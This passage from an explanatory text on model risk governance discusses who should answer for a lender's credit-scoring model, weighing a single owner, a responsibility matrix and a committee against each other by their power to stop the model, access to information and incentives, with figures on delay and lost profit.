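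At the lender, the underwriter is the most exposed to this kind of blame, because she has 8.4 minutes for each case and her name is on the refusal. Naming a senior manager helps her, because the first question then goes to somebody who can change the number of reviewers or stop using the model. But a manager can end up in the same position as the operators. The chief risk officer saw a stability index of 0.023, which meant that the distribution of inputs had hardly changed, and he could easily have taken it to mean that the inputs were sound.

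The UK regime gives the manager some protection, since the regulator has to show that she failed to take reasonable steps. Her employer can dismiss her without showing that. Someone who took over the job a week before the labels changed, or a head of compliance with no power to delay a model, could be a convenient scapegoat. Whether a manager controls a model or only takes the blame for it depends on whether she can stop it, get evidence about it and gain anything by using either power.

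### A single owner, a matrix or a committee

Lenders have three common ways to assign responsibility for a model. They can name a single owner. They can draw up a responsibility matrix, a table that lists every task with who performs it, who answers for it and who must be consulted. Or they can make a committee responsible for the model, with a member from each team.

| Arrangement | Authority to stop the model | Access to information | Incentive to act |
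|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | Clear, if the lender grants it in writing | Limited to what other teams send her, unless she can order tests | Strong, but she may also earn revenue from the loans |
| Responsibility matrix | Often missing, because each person controls one task | Good for listed tasks | Weak for anything that falls between two tasks |
| Committee | Strong on paper, but members have to meet first | Broad, though members may all read the same report | Spread thinly among the members |

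The matrix is the easiest to defend to an auditor, but it would have helped the nurse least. It would have assigned "approve data feeds" and "monitor model inputs" to named people, but nobody would have been assigned to check that "wages" still meant what it used to, because nobody had thought of that task. The FCA wants to know who has day-to-day oversight and who is ultimately accountable, which is a reason to have a matrix, but the matrix needs an owner who looks for missing tasks.

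A committee is the most likely of the three to notice such a gap, as long as its members talk to each other. Its main weakness is delay. If it meets once a month, the next meeting is on average about 15 days after a fault appears, and at 50 applicants a day the fault would affect about 750 more people before then. A committee also brings back the moral hazard in teams, since each member bears only a share of the loss when nobody runs a check.

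A single owner could act the same afternoon, but she would have to weigh the lost profit. The software approves about 600 loans a day, each with an expected profit of at least 336, so a complete halt would give up more than 200,000 a day. She would hesitate to do that over a mislabelled wage. She needs a smaller intervention, such as sending everyone flagged for irregular deposits to a reviewer. That could add up to 150 cases a day and cut the time reviewers have for each case from 8.4 minutes to 4.8. Someone would then read the nurse's bank statements, though the arrangement would be a poor one for more than a few days.

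A lender can combine the three. The head of consumer lending would answer for the result, a matrix would record who does each task, and a committee would settle questions that can wait, such as where to set the cut-offs or how large a gap in approval rates to accept. The chief risk officer should also be able to pause the model without anyone else's approval, so that either executive could act on the day the flags jumped to 150. Restarting the model should require both executives' signatures, so that neither could switch it back on before somebody had found out why the flags jumped.
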